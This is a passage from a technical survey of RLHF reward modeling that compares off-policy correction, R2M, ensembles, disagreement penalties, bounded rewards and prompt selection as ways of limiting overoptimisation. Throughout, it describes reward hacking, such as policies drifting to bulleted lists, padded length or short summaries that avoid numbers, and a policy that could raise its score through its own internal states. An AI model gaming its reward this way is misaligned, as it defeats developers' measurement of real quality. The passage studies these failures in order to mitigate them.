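*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* avoids the cost of new labels by giving more weight to old pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. Its method, OCRM, needs the original pairs and the probabilities that the initial policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the current policy $\pi$ give to each answer. The weight of a pair is

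$$w(x,y_c,y_r)=\frac{\pi(y_c|x)\,\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}.$$

The labellers' choice probabilities cancel, because their preference between two given answers does not depend on which policy wrote them. Multiplying each pair's loss by $w$ therefore gives, on average, the loss on pairs from the current policy.

In the example, fitting the reward model to unlimited unweighted data from the initial policy always gives a slope of 1. Once the policy averages 2.25 everyday comparisons, the best slope for its answers is −0.25, and minimizing the weighted loss on unlimited data would give that slope. If the reward model could represent the true reward exactly, unlimited data would produce the same reward model with or without the weights.

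With limited data, a few pairs can dominate the loss. Suppose the initial policy uses six everyday comparisons in 1% of its answers and the current policy in 50%, a KL divergence of only 1.6 nats. A dataset of 10,000 pairs would then typically look like this:

| Answers with six everyday comparisons | Number of pairs | Weight of each pair | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9,801 | 0.26 | 25% |
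| One | 198 | 25 | 50% |
| Both | 1 | 2,500 | 25% |

A single label has a quarter of the total weight, and there is a 37% chance that the dataset contains no such pair. The error bound for OCRM grows in proportion to the largest possible weight and shrinks, at best, with the square root of the number of labeled pairs, so offsetting a weight of 2,500 would take about six million times as many pairs.

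For two Gaussian policies with the same spread, the effective number of pairs is roughly the actual number times $e^{-4\,\mathrm{KL}}$. At a KL of 0.5 nats, 100,000 pairs count as about 13,500, and at 2 nats they count as about 34. At 3.1 nats, where the example's policy averages 2.25 everyday comparisons, they count as less than one. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same problem, for the tilted policy, as prediction with exponential weights. With $\beta=0.1$, raising both answers' scores by one point multiplies a pair's weight by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

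### How much the weights contribute

For language models, OCRM therefore flattens the weights severely. It first replaces the denominator with a mixture of 90% of the initial distribution and 10% of the current one, which limits each weight to 10. It then raises the result to the power 0.001. The final weights are at most $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002, and a pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely still has a weight of about 0.90. This prevents a few pairs from dominating, but it also removes most of the correction, and the guarantee for unflattened weights no longer applies.

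The experiments nevertheless show clear gains. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled about 278,000 pairs for the summarisation task and judged how often the trained policies' answers beat reference answers. OCRM retrained the reward model every 100,000 samples and each time made the latest policy the new KL reference. One baseline, RLP-SPG, also retrained the reward model on the policy's outputs, but with artificial labels that favoured answers with the same meaning as many of the policy's other answers.

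| Task and policy | PPO | DPO | RLP-SPG | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia-1B | 62.9% | 43.7% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80.5% | 76.1% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | 47.3% | 64.8% | – | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia-6.9B (GRPO instead of PPO) | 64.9% | 70.3% | – | 79.8% |
| Short chat answers, Pythia-1B | 21.3% | 12.4% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
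| Short chat answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.1% | 67.6% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

Only the first row is an average of several runs. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, and the win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4%.

Much of OCRM's gain over PPO came from moving the KL reference. In a single-run comparison on summaries, PPO reached 59.6% and full OCRM 71.7%. Keeping the old reward model and changing only the KL reference reached 67.5%, about two thirds of the improvement. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty did not match OCRM. The remaining gain may come from the importance weights or from retraining the reward model from a new random start. No comparison included a reward model retrained with equal weights, which would have separated these explanations. Because the weights were nearly equal, the results are weak evidence for importance weighting itself.

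On summaries, two stages of OCRM with 200,000 samples beat PPO with 300,000. Training with three stages took 653 minutes instead of 549, because each retraining of the reward model added 52 minutes. Retraining more often gave worse results, probably because the method resets PPO's value function at each switch and the new one is inaccurate at first. More stages continued to help, though the win rate levelled off at about 75% after five. The paper does not report reward variance, so it is unclear whether the retrained reward models restored score differences that the old one had lost.

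### Reading the policy's internal states

R2M, the Real-Time Aligned Reward Model of Huang and colleagues, also gives the reward model the policy's last-layer internal states, recorded as the policy writes each answer, with one list of numbers per token. An attention layer compares these states with the reward model's own summary of the answer and extracts what helps to predict the score. R2M mixes the extracted information with the original summary, gradually increasing its weight up to 30% or 40%.

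After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring of the eight answers in each group and treats them as a chosen and a rejected answer. It trains only the attention layer and the scoring layer on these pairs and leaves the large network underneath unchanged. This training takes little enough compute to run at every step and needs no new human labels.

Huang and colleagues measured win rates using a language model as the judge. The chat results use AlpacaEval 2, a standard benchmark, with a correction for answer length.

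| Training method | Chat, Llama-3-8B | Chat, Qwen2.5-3B | Summaries, Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 22.9% | 15.5% | 42.3% |
| RLOO with a fixed reward model | 28.4% | 21.9% | 75.3% |
| RLOO, updating only the scoring layer | 31.0% | 23.2% | 66.9% |
| RLOO with policy states, no updating | 24.4% | 15.8% | 50.6% |
| RLOO with R2M | 34.5% | 24.8% | 81.6% |

The policy's states helped only when the reward model learned to use them. The Llama policy reached 25.4% when random noise replaced the states. The R2M policies moved further from the initial policy than those trained with RLOO alone, while their win rates improved.

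R2M was between 77% and 79% accurate on held-out preference pairs, compared with 72.3% for the fixed reward model. The pairs came from an existing dataset, so these figures don't measure R2M's accuracy on the answers its own policy has learned to write. The study also has no gold-reward curve, so it cannot show whether overoptimisation begins later with R2M.

### Wider score gaps

Training the reward model on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers pushes their scores further apart. This should speed up RLOO, whose updates grow with the score gaps, but it has less effect on the size of GRPO's updates. The wider gaps may also be needed, since Huang and colleagues found that R2M's scores within a group became nearly equal late in training, more so than a fixed reward model's scores.

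They therefore add an entropy loss that is supposed to widen the gaps between scores. It standardises the scores in a group, turns them into probabilities with a softmax, and penalises probabilities that are nearly equal. But dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so the loss is the same whether the best answer leads the others by 0.001 or by 1. Their theoretical argument assumes that the probabilities become equal as the scores converge. Standardisation prevents this unless the scores tie exactly or a small constant in the denominator outweighs the standard deviation.

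The entropy loss changes the pattern of scores instead. In a group of eight answers, the loss is lowest when one answer scores higher than the other seven and those seven are tied. GRPO then gives the top answer the largest possible advantage, even if its higher score is due to noise. Removing the entropy loss lowered the Llama win rate from 34.5% to 32.3%, so the loss apparently helped, but probably not in the way the theory describes.

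### A judge that learns from its own scores

R2M's labels come from its own scores, which can help if its errors are random. If a reward model ranks 72% of pairs correctly and its errors are independent Gaussian noise, the highest-scoring of eight answers is truly better than the lowest-scoring one about 94% of the time.

Systematic errors instead get worse when a reward model trains on its own labels. If it gives its highest scores to explanations with six everyday comparisons, every pair it labels in their favour trains it to score them higher still. In a linear reward model, a training step on a self-labelled pair always widens the gap between the two scores. The summarisation results show that this risk is real, since updating only the scoring layer on self-made labels lowered the win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%. RLP-SPG, which also uses artificial labels, did worse than ordinary PPO in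 three of four tests.

Reading the policy's internal states gives the reward model more information, but it also makes the reward model depend on the policy it scores. If those states don't distinguish a sound explanation from a plausible wrong one, they can't help the reward model do so. The score of a fixed text can also change just because the policy's weights have changed. RLOO only makes high-scoring answers more likely, so it doesn't directly train the policy to produce high-scoring internal states. An algorithm that passed gradients through the reward model into those states would let the policy raise its score without improving the text. Even with RLOO, a rising R2M score is poor evidence of improvement, so developers need to check for progress with a separate, fixed judge or human ratings.

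*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses self-made labels more cautiously. Its reward model also predicts the average score for each prompt, and training raises the scores of answers above this average and lowers the scores of those below it. Early in training, the method ignores answers close to the average. It also drops any prompt whose remaining answers all fall on one side. The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and the trained policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 51.7% to 54.2%. Widening the existing gaps between scores can help the policy learn faster, but this method also has no outside source that could correct a shared, systematic error.

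According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), purely self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable judge, and human preference data remain necessary. *Cooper* (2025) offers an alternative for tasks with checkable answers. It updates the reward model and the policy together, using rules that identify correct answers with high precision to supply reliable positive examples. These rules provide an independent check on the reward model's scores, but nobody has an equivalent check for whether a ten-year-old would find an explanation of the sky clear.

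## Changing the reward to make training safer or faster

Developers who can't get new labels can still change how they turn a reward model's scores into the reward that the policy maximises. Some changes restrain the policy where the scores may be wrong, and others spread the scores out so that the policy learns faster. These aims often conflict, since an unusual answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

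### Combining several reward models

One option is to train an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ of one answer:

$$\bar r=\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\qquad \min_i r_i,\qquad \bar r-\lambda s^2,\quad\text{where } s^2=\frac1k\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2 .$$

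The third formula penalises ensemble disagreement, measured by the variance $s^2$. Here is how the three formulas treat four explanations of the sky, with $\lambda=0.5$:

| Explanation | Three models' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one comparison | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Bad, six comparisons | 3.0, 2.4, −0.6 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Better than usual, in a new style | 2.6, 1.8, 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
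| Bad, a long bulleted list | 2.2, 2.0, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

With $\beta=0.5$, using the mean makes the answer with six comparisons 3.3 times as likely relative to the ordinary answer, while using the minimum makes it a twentieth as likely. But the minimum also makes the better answer a third less likely, whereas the mean makes it four times as likely and the penalised score makes it about twice as likely. All three models overrate the bulleted list, so it becomes six to seven times as likely under every formula.

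Averaging also lowers reward variance without necessarily slowing real improvement. Suppose again that quality has a standard deviation of 0.1 across the policy's answers and each reward model adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The reward variance is 0.10 with one model and 0.028 with the mean of five. The covariance between reward and quality is 0.01 in both cases, so the true reward initially rises just as fast along the tilted path. GRPO divides by the reward's standard deviation, so averaging makes the part of the advantage that reflects quality almost twice as large.

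Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-12,500 sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score over that of the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In direct comparisons with noisy labels, though, the ensembles' answers beat those of single models only about 58% of the time, and the plain mean did nearly as well as the two cautious formulas. But the mean overoptimised with noisy labels, while the cautious formulas showed no decline.

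Under PPO, using the lowest score from several reward models, or penalising disagreement between them, prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. The reward models also disagreed more as training went on. With noisy labels, disagreement rose about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean score, but only about 20% when the reward included a disagreement penalty.

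### Errors that every model shares

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) studied reward models trained on human preferences instead of a gold model's labels. The researchers pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. Within each group of 25, accuracy on held-out pairs of summaries or chat answers had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet two models from different pretraining runs picked different answers as the best of 16 for more than half of the prompts. Reinforcement learning made their rankings diverge further, especially with a weak KL penalty. Test accuracy therefore did not show how differently the models would score an optimised policy's answers.

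Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models worked best when the members came from different pretraining runs. On summaries, with the largest models and best-of-N selection, outputs chosen using these ensembles beat the initial policy's outputs 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single reward models. Unlike Coste and colleagues, they found that taking the minimum of the members' scores generally worked worse than the alternatives, and that taking the mean was best or close to it.

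They also found errors that no ensemble removed. In the chat training data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists, but after RLHF with an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. In summarisation, the policy's outputs doubled in length. When the reward measured factual accuracy, the policy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which gave it fewer chances to make mistakes.

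The models in an ensemble can agree on a score that the data don't determine. In the earlier example of a linear reward model, answers with more correct steps were always longer too, so the comparisons did not determine the score of a padded answer, and gradient descent from zero gave it 3.5. If each model instead starts from random weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, the scores for the padded answer differ by only about 0.035 between models. They are close because the models started from similar weights, which gives no information about whether 3.5 is right. Using different pretraining runs helps because it gives the models different features.

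Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a version of this for the mean. As the number of models $n$ in the ensemble grows, the tilted policy approaches the one that the average reward model would produce, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. If the average model is biased, the policy converges to the biased result. For scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the worst-case constant in their bound is about five billion, so the theorem is no practical guide to how many models are enough.

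Ensembles multiply the compute needed for the reward model, and several methods try to avoid this. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one shared network several linear scoring layers and takes the minimum of their scores. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for an uncertainty estimate that developers could add to a single trained reward model. Scoring layers on one network may share even more of their errors than separate reward models do, given what Eisenstein and colleagues found about shared pretraining.

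### How large the penalty should be

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three formulas from one expression:

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big).$$

This is the lowest average score an adversary could produce by reweighting the models, with a penalty of $\beta$ per nat of reweighting. It approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the minimum as $\beta$ shrinks. If the scores are Gaussian, it equals the mean minus $s^2/(2\beta)$, which is the disagreement penalty with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. Hahami and colleagues suggest this value of $\lambda$ as the default, using the KL coefficient of the RLHF objective as $\beta$.

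With $\beta=1$, the exact expression gives 0.42 for the answer with six comparisons, and the Gaussian version gives 0.36. With $\beta=0.1$, the exact expression gives −0.49, but the Gaussian version gives −10.8, far below the lowest of the three scores. Hahami and colleagues note this problem but still recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, because the shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from so few scores. The variance is also hard to estimate, and with five models the estimate of $s^2$ has a relative error of about 71%.

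A drawback of the exact expression is that, at the KL coefficients developers commonly use, it is almost the same as taking the minimum. It always lies between the minimum and the minimum plus $\beta\log k$, a range of only 0.16 for five models and $\beta=0.1$. The Gaussian default is even harsher. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, it sets $\lambda$ to 50, while Coste and colleagues got good results with 0.5. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, and they allow that the two coefficients need not be equal, so $\lambda$ still has to be tuned.

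Without the adversary, the derivation gives a second version in which uncertainty *raises* an answer's effective reward. With $\beta=1$, the answer with six comparisons gets 2.4 instead of its mean of 1.6. Uncertainty about the reward does not by itself justify pessimism, which is a precaution against reward hacking.

### A stronger KL penalty where models disagree

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, leave the average score alone and weight the KL penalty by disagreement. The policy maximises

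$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\bar r(y)-\beta\,s^2(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big],\qquad\text{with optimum}\qquad \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\frac{\bar r(y)-c}{\beta\,s^2(y)}-1,$$

where $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. (The paper prints the optimum without $c$, which is correct only if the models disagree equally about every answer.) The more the models disagree about an answer, the less a high score can raise its probability.

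The method also removes most of the KL penalty's protection when all the models make the same mistake, because it weakens the penalty where they agree. In the table of explanations, $s^2$ is 2.48 for the answer with six comparisons and 0.027 for the bulleted list, so the penalty on the list is 93 times weaker.

Banerjee and Gopalan prove that a related method, which limits a weighted squared distance instead of KL, is less likely than its unweighted version to leave the policy worse than it started. The proof assumes the errors are Gaussian, with mean zero, and independent between answers, which rules out shared errors. In their simulations, the benefit nearly vanished when disagreement was similar for all answers.

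Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, tested the weighted KL penalty on language models. They trained GPT-2 with an ensemble of ten reward models, 80 times with the weighted penalty and 80 times with an ordinary one. The variance of the final true reward across runs was 0.012 with the weighted penalty and 0.076 with the ordinary one. The averages were 0.34 and 0.31, a difference that chance could easily explain. Six further experiments, some with larger policies, used a language model as judge. The weighted penalty cut the variance between runs by a factor of 2.5 to 9 and again left the average unchanged.

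More predictable results are useful, but they may come partly from a stronger penalty overall. In the published algorithm, the ordinary penalty has a coefficient of 1 and the weighted one $s^2$. The judge gave a range of plausible scores on a scale from 1 to 100, and a range 20 points wide corresponds to $s^2=33$. A penalty that strong keeps the policy close to where it started, which by itself would make the runs more alike.

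### Bounded rewards

A developer with only one reward model can limit how much any single score counts. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) call an answer good if people would prefer it to a reference answer with score $r_0$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an answer with score $r$ is good is $\sigma(r-r_0)$. For the tilted policy to favour answers in proportion to this probability raised to the power $1/\beta$, the reward has to be the probability's logarithm, $\log\sigma(r-r_0)$.

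Suppose people would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Few readers would notice a difference between the two answers, but with raw scores and $\beta=1$, the tilted policy raises the probability of the second relative to the first by a factor of 10. With the log-sigmoid reward, the factor is 1.01. At $\beta=0.1$, the factors are about 11 billion with raw scores and 1.09 with the log-sigmoid reward.

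Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the probability $\sigma(r-r_0)$ itself, averaged over one or more reference answers from the initial policy. This reward always lies between 0 and 1. The table shows what both transformations do to the reward variance of four equally likely answers:

| Scores minus the reference score | Raw variance | After sigmoid | After log-sigmoid |
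|---|---|---|---|
| −7, −6, −5, −4 | 1.25 | 0.00004 | 1.24 |
| −1, 0, 1, 2 | 1.25 | 0.054 | 0.21 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1.25 | 0.00004 | 0.00005 |
| −1, 0, 1, 12 | 27.5 | 0.074 | 0.24 |

In the last row, an answer with a suspiciously high score leads the next best by 11 points before the sigmoid and by 0.27 after it. But the sigmoid can also slow learning. In the third row, where the policy's answers all score well above the reference, it shrinks the variance more than a thousandfold compared with the second row, and plain policy gradient almost stops. This keeps the policy from following the scores further if they were wrong, but it also loses possible improvements if they were right.

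Changing the reward can also slow the start of training. Fu and colleagues tried a shifted sigmoid, $\sigma(3(r-r_0-3))$, whose slope at the reference score $r_0$ is about 675 times smaller than the ordinary sigmoid's. The policy's early win rates were lower, as the theory of reward variance predicts, and reward hacking still appeared later in training.

In their main comparison, they trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch and measured how often its answers beat the initial policy's on AlpacaEval 2, with the correction for length:

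| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Score from one model with the averaged weights of five | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its limits followed the running mean, so they rose along with the scores. When Fu and colleagues continued training for a second epoch, the win rate held steady with the sigmoid but declined with min-max rescaling and with averaged weights.

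The baseline's win rate of 0.1% means that the run had collapsed, and its KL coefficient was only 0.005. In a separate test, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate of the model trained on the raw reward. The sigmoid mainly kept the model good for longer during training, so developers could be less exact about when to stop. It did little to improve a run's best checkpoint.

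The sigmoid helped less under GRPO than under PPO. Fu and colleagues think that extreme scores mainly harm PPO's value function, which GRPO does not have. With Llama-3.1-8B, the GRPO win rate ended near 62% with the sigmoid and 52% without, after both had declined. With Qwen3-4B, the raw reward did slightly better, at 84% against 81%. GRPO's normalisation may also explain the smaller benefit. It scales the tiny differences left by the sigmoid back up, so training does not slow down. For example, scores of 4, 5, 6 and 7 passed through the sigmoid still give advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91.

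A bounded reward also leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, at least with a single reference answer, so it doesn't affect best-of-N. It doesn't make the tilted policy safe either. With a KL coefficient of 0.005, a reward lead of 0.5 still multiplies an answer's relative probability by $e^{100}$. A bounded reward protects by slowing training at high scores, but only partially. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's preference probabilities stopped tracking actual win rates above about 0.8, where the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope.

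### Larger margins

To speed up learning, developers can instead train the reward model to separate answers more widely. A margin $m$ in the Bradley-Terry loss does this:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-m\big).$$

If people choose one answer over another 73% of the time, minimising the ordinary loss gives a score gap of 1.0. With $m=1$, the gap grows to 1.64. It stays at zero if people are evenly split. The wider gaps raise reward variance, but they also make the scores overconfident, since a gap of 1.64 normally means that people choose the higher-scoring answer 84% of the time.

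The margin also widens gaps that the reward model has the wrong way round. Suppose the reward model has learned to prefer some kind of bad answer by 1.0, and the margin turns this into 1.64. With $\beta=0.5$, the tilted policy multiplies the odds of those answers relative to the others by 27 instead of 7. Under plain policy gradient without a KL penalty, multiplying every gap by 1.64 brings the policy to the same place in 61% of the training time, whether that place is better or worse than the start. If the true reward was going to fall, it falls sooner, so developers have fewer checkpoints in which to notice.

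A margin that widens all gaps by the same factor therefore achieves no more than scaling the rewards. A margin could add information if it depended on how strongly people preferred the chosen answer, which binary labels don't record. Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose training reward models on the strength of preferences to limit the size of the models' errors directly. They give a theoretical reason for this but did not test it.

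### Choosing and changing prompts

Reward variance also depends on the prompt, so developers can raise it by choosing prompts, without changing the reward model. Leng and colleagues score each prompt by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers among the policy's samples, plus a term for how much the samples differ in wording. They draw part of each batch in proportion to this score and the rest at random, to keep the training data broad. If the score included only the first term, the part drawn by score would include a problem that the policy solves half the time about 25 times as often as one it solves 1% of the time. The scores go out of date as the policy improves, so the method must regularly sample new answers to every prompt. Leng and colleagues report more stable training and better results in mathematics and logic.

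Their rewards came from checking answers against known solutions. With a learned reward model, high variance can come from the model's errors as easily as from differences in quality. Suppose that on one prompt quality has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the reward model's errors 0.3, and on a second prompt the figures are 0.3 and 0.05. The reward variance is then 0.100 on the first and 0.093 on the second. Selecting prompts by variance would slightly favour the first, even though nine tenths of its variance is error.

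Kim and colleagues instead have a second language model add requirements to prompts whose answers seem equally good. For the prompt about the sky, it might ask for an explanation without the word "light", a requirement that only some answers would meet. The model also adds matching criteria to the rubric, so the reward reflects the new requirement.

The comparisons suggest that the choice of prompts matters. Adding requirements to prompts where the policy's answers looked alike gave an average benchmark score of 52.0, compared with 50.5 for unchanged prompts and 50.2 for prompts made harder without regard to the policy. Choosing prompts by the gap between reward scores and rewriting them completely gave 51.0. Adding requirements to every prompt, or to randomly chosen ones, also worked less well than the main method. These differences are small, and the reported standard errors of 0.1 to 0.4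 cover only repeated evaluations, not variation between training runs. The rewards came from a judge with a rubric, so it's unclear whether the method works as well with a reward model trained on comparisons.

### Effects and costs

| Method | Reward variance | Errors far from the data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of an ensemble | Falls as independent errors cancel | Reduces independent errors, keeps shared ones | Training and running several reward models |
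| Minimum, or mean minus a disagreement penalty | Can rise or fall | Lowers scores where models disagree, including those of good new answers; keeps shared errors | Same as the mean, plus tuning $\lambda$ for the penalty |
| KL penalty weighted by disagreement | No direct effect on the scores | Holds the policy back where models disagree, but gives it more freedom where they share an error | An ensemble, or a judge that gives a range of scores |
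| Sigmoid of the score minus a reference | Falls sharply for very high and very low scores | Limits the lead of inflated scores, keeps wrong rankings | At least one reference answer per prompt |
| Log-sigmoid | Falls sharply for high scores, hardly changes for very low ones | Same as the sigmoid for inflated scores | A reference score for each prompt |
| Larger margins in reward model training | Rises | Can widen wrong gaps and speed up harm | Almost none, unless labellers also rate how strong each preference is |
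| Sampling prompts by reward variance | Rises on average across a batch | Can favour prompts on which the reward model is erratic | New samples for every prompt at regular intervals |
| Adding requirements to prompts | Aims to raise it where answers looked equally good | Does not correct them; relies on the judge | A second language model to compare answers and write requirements |
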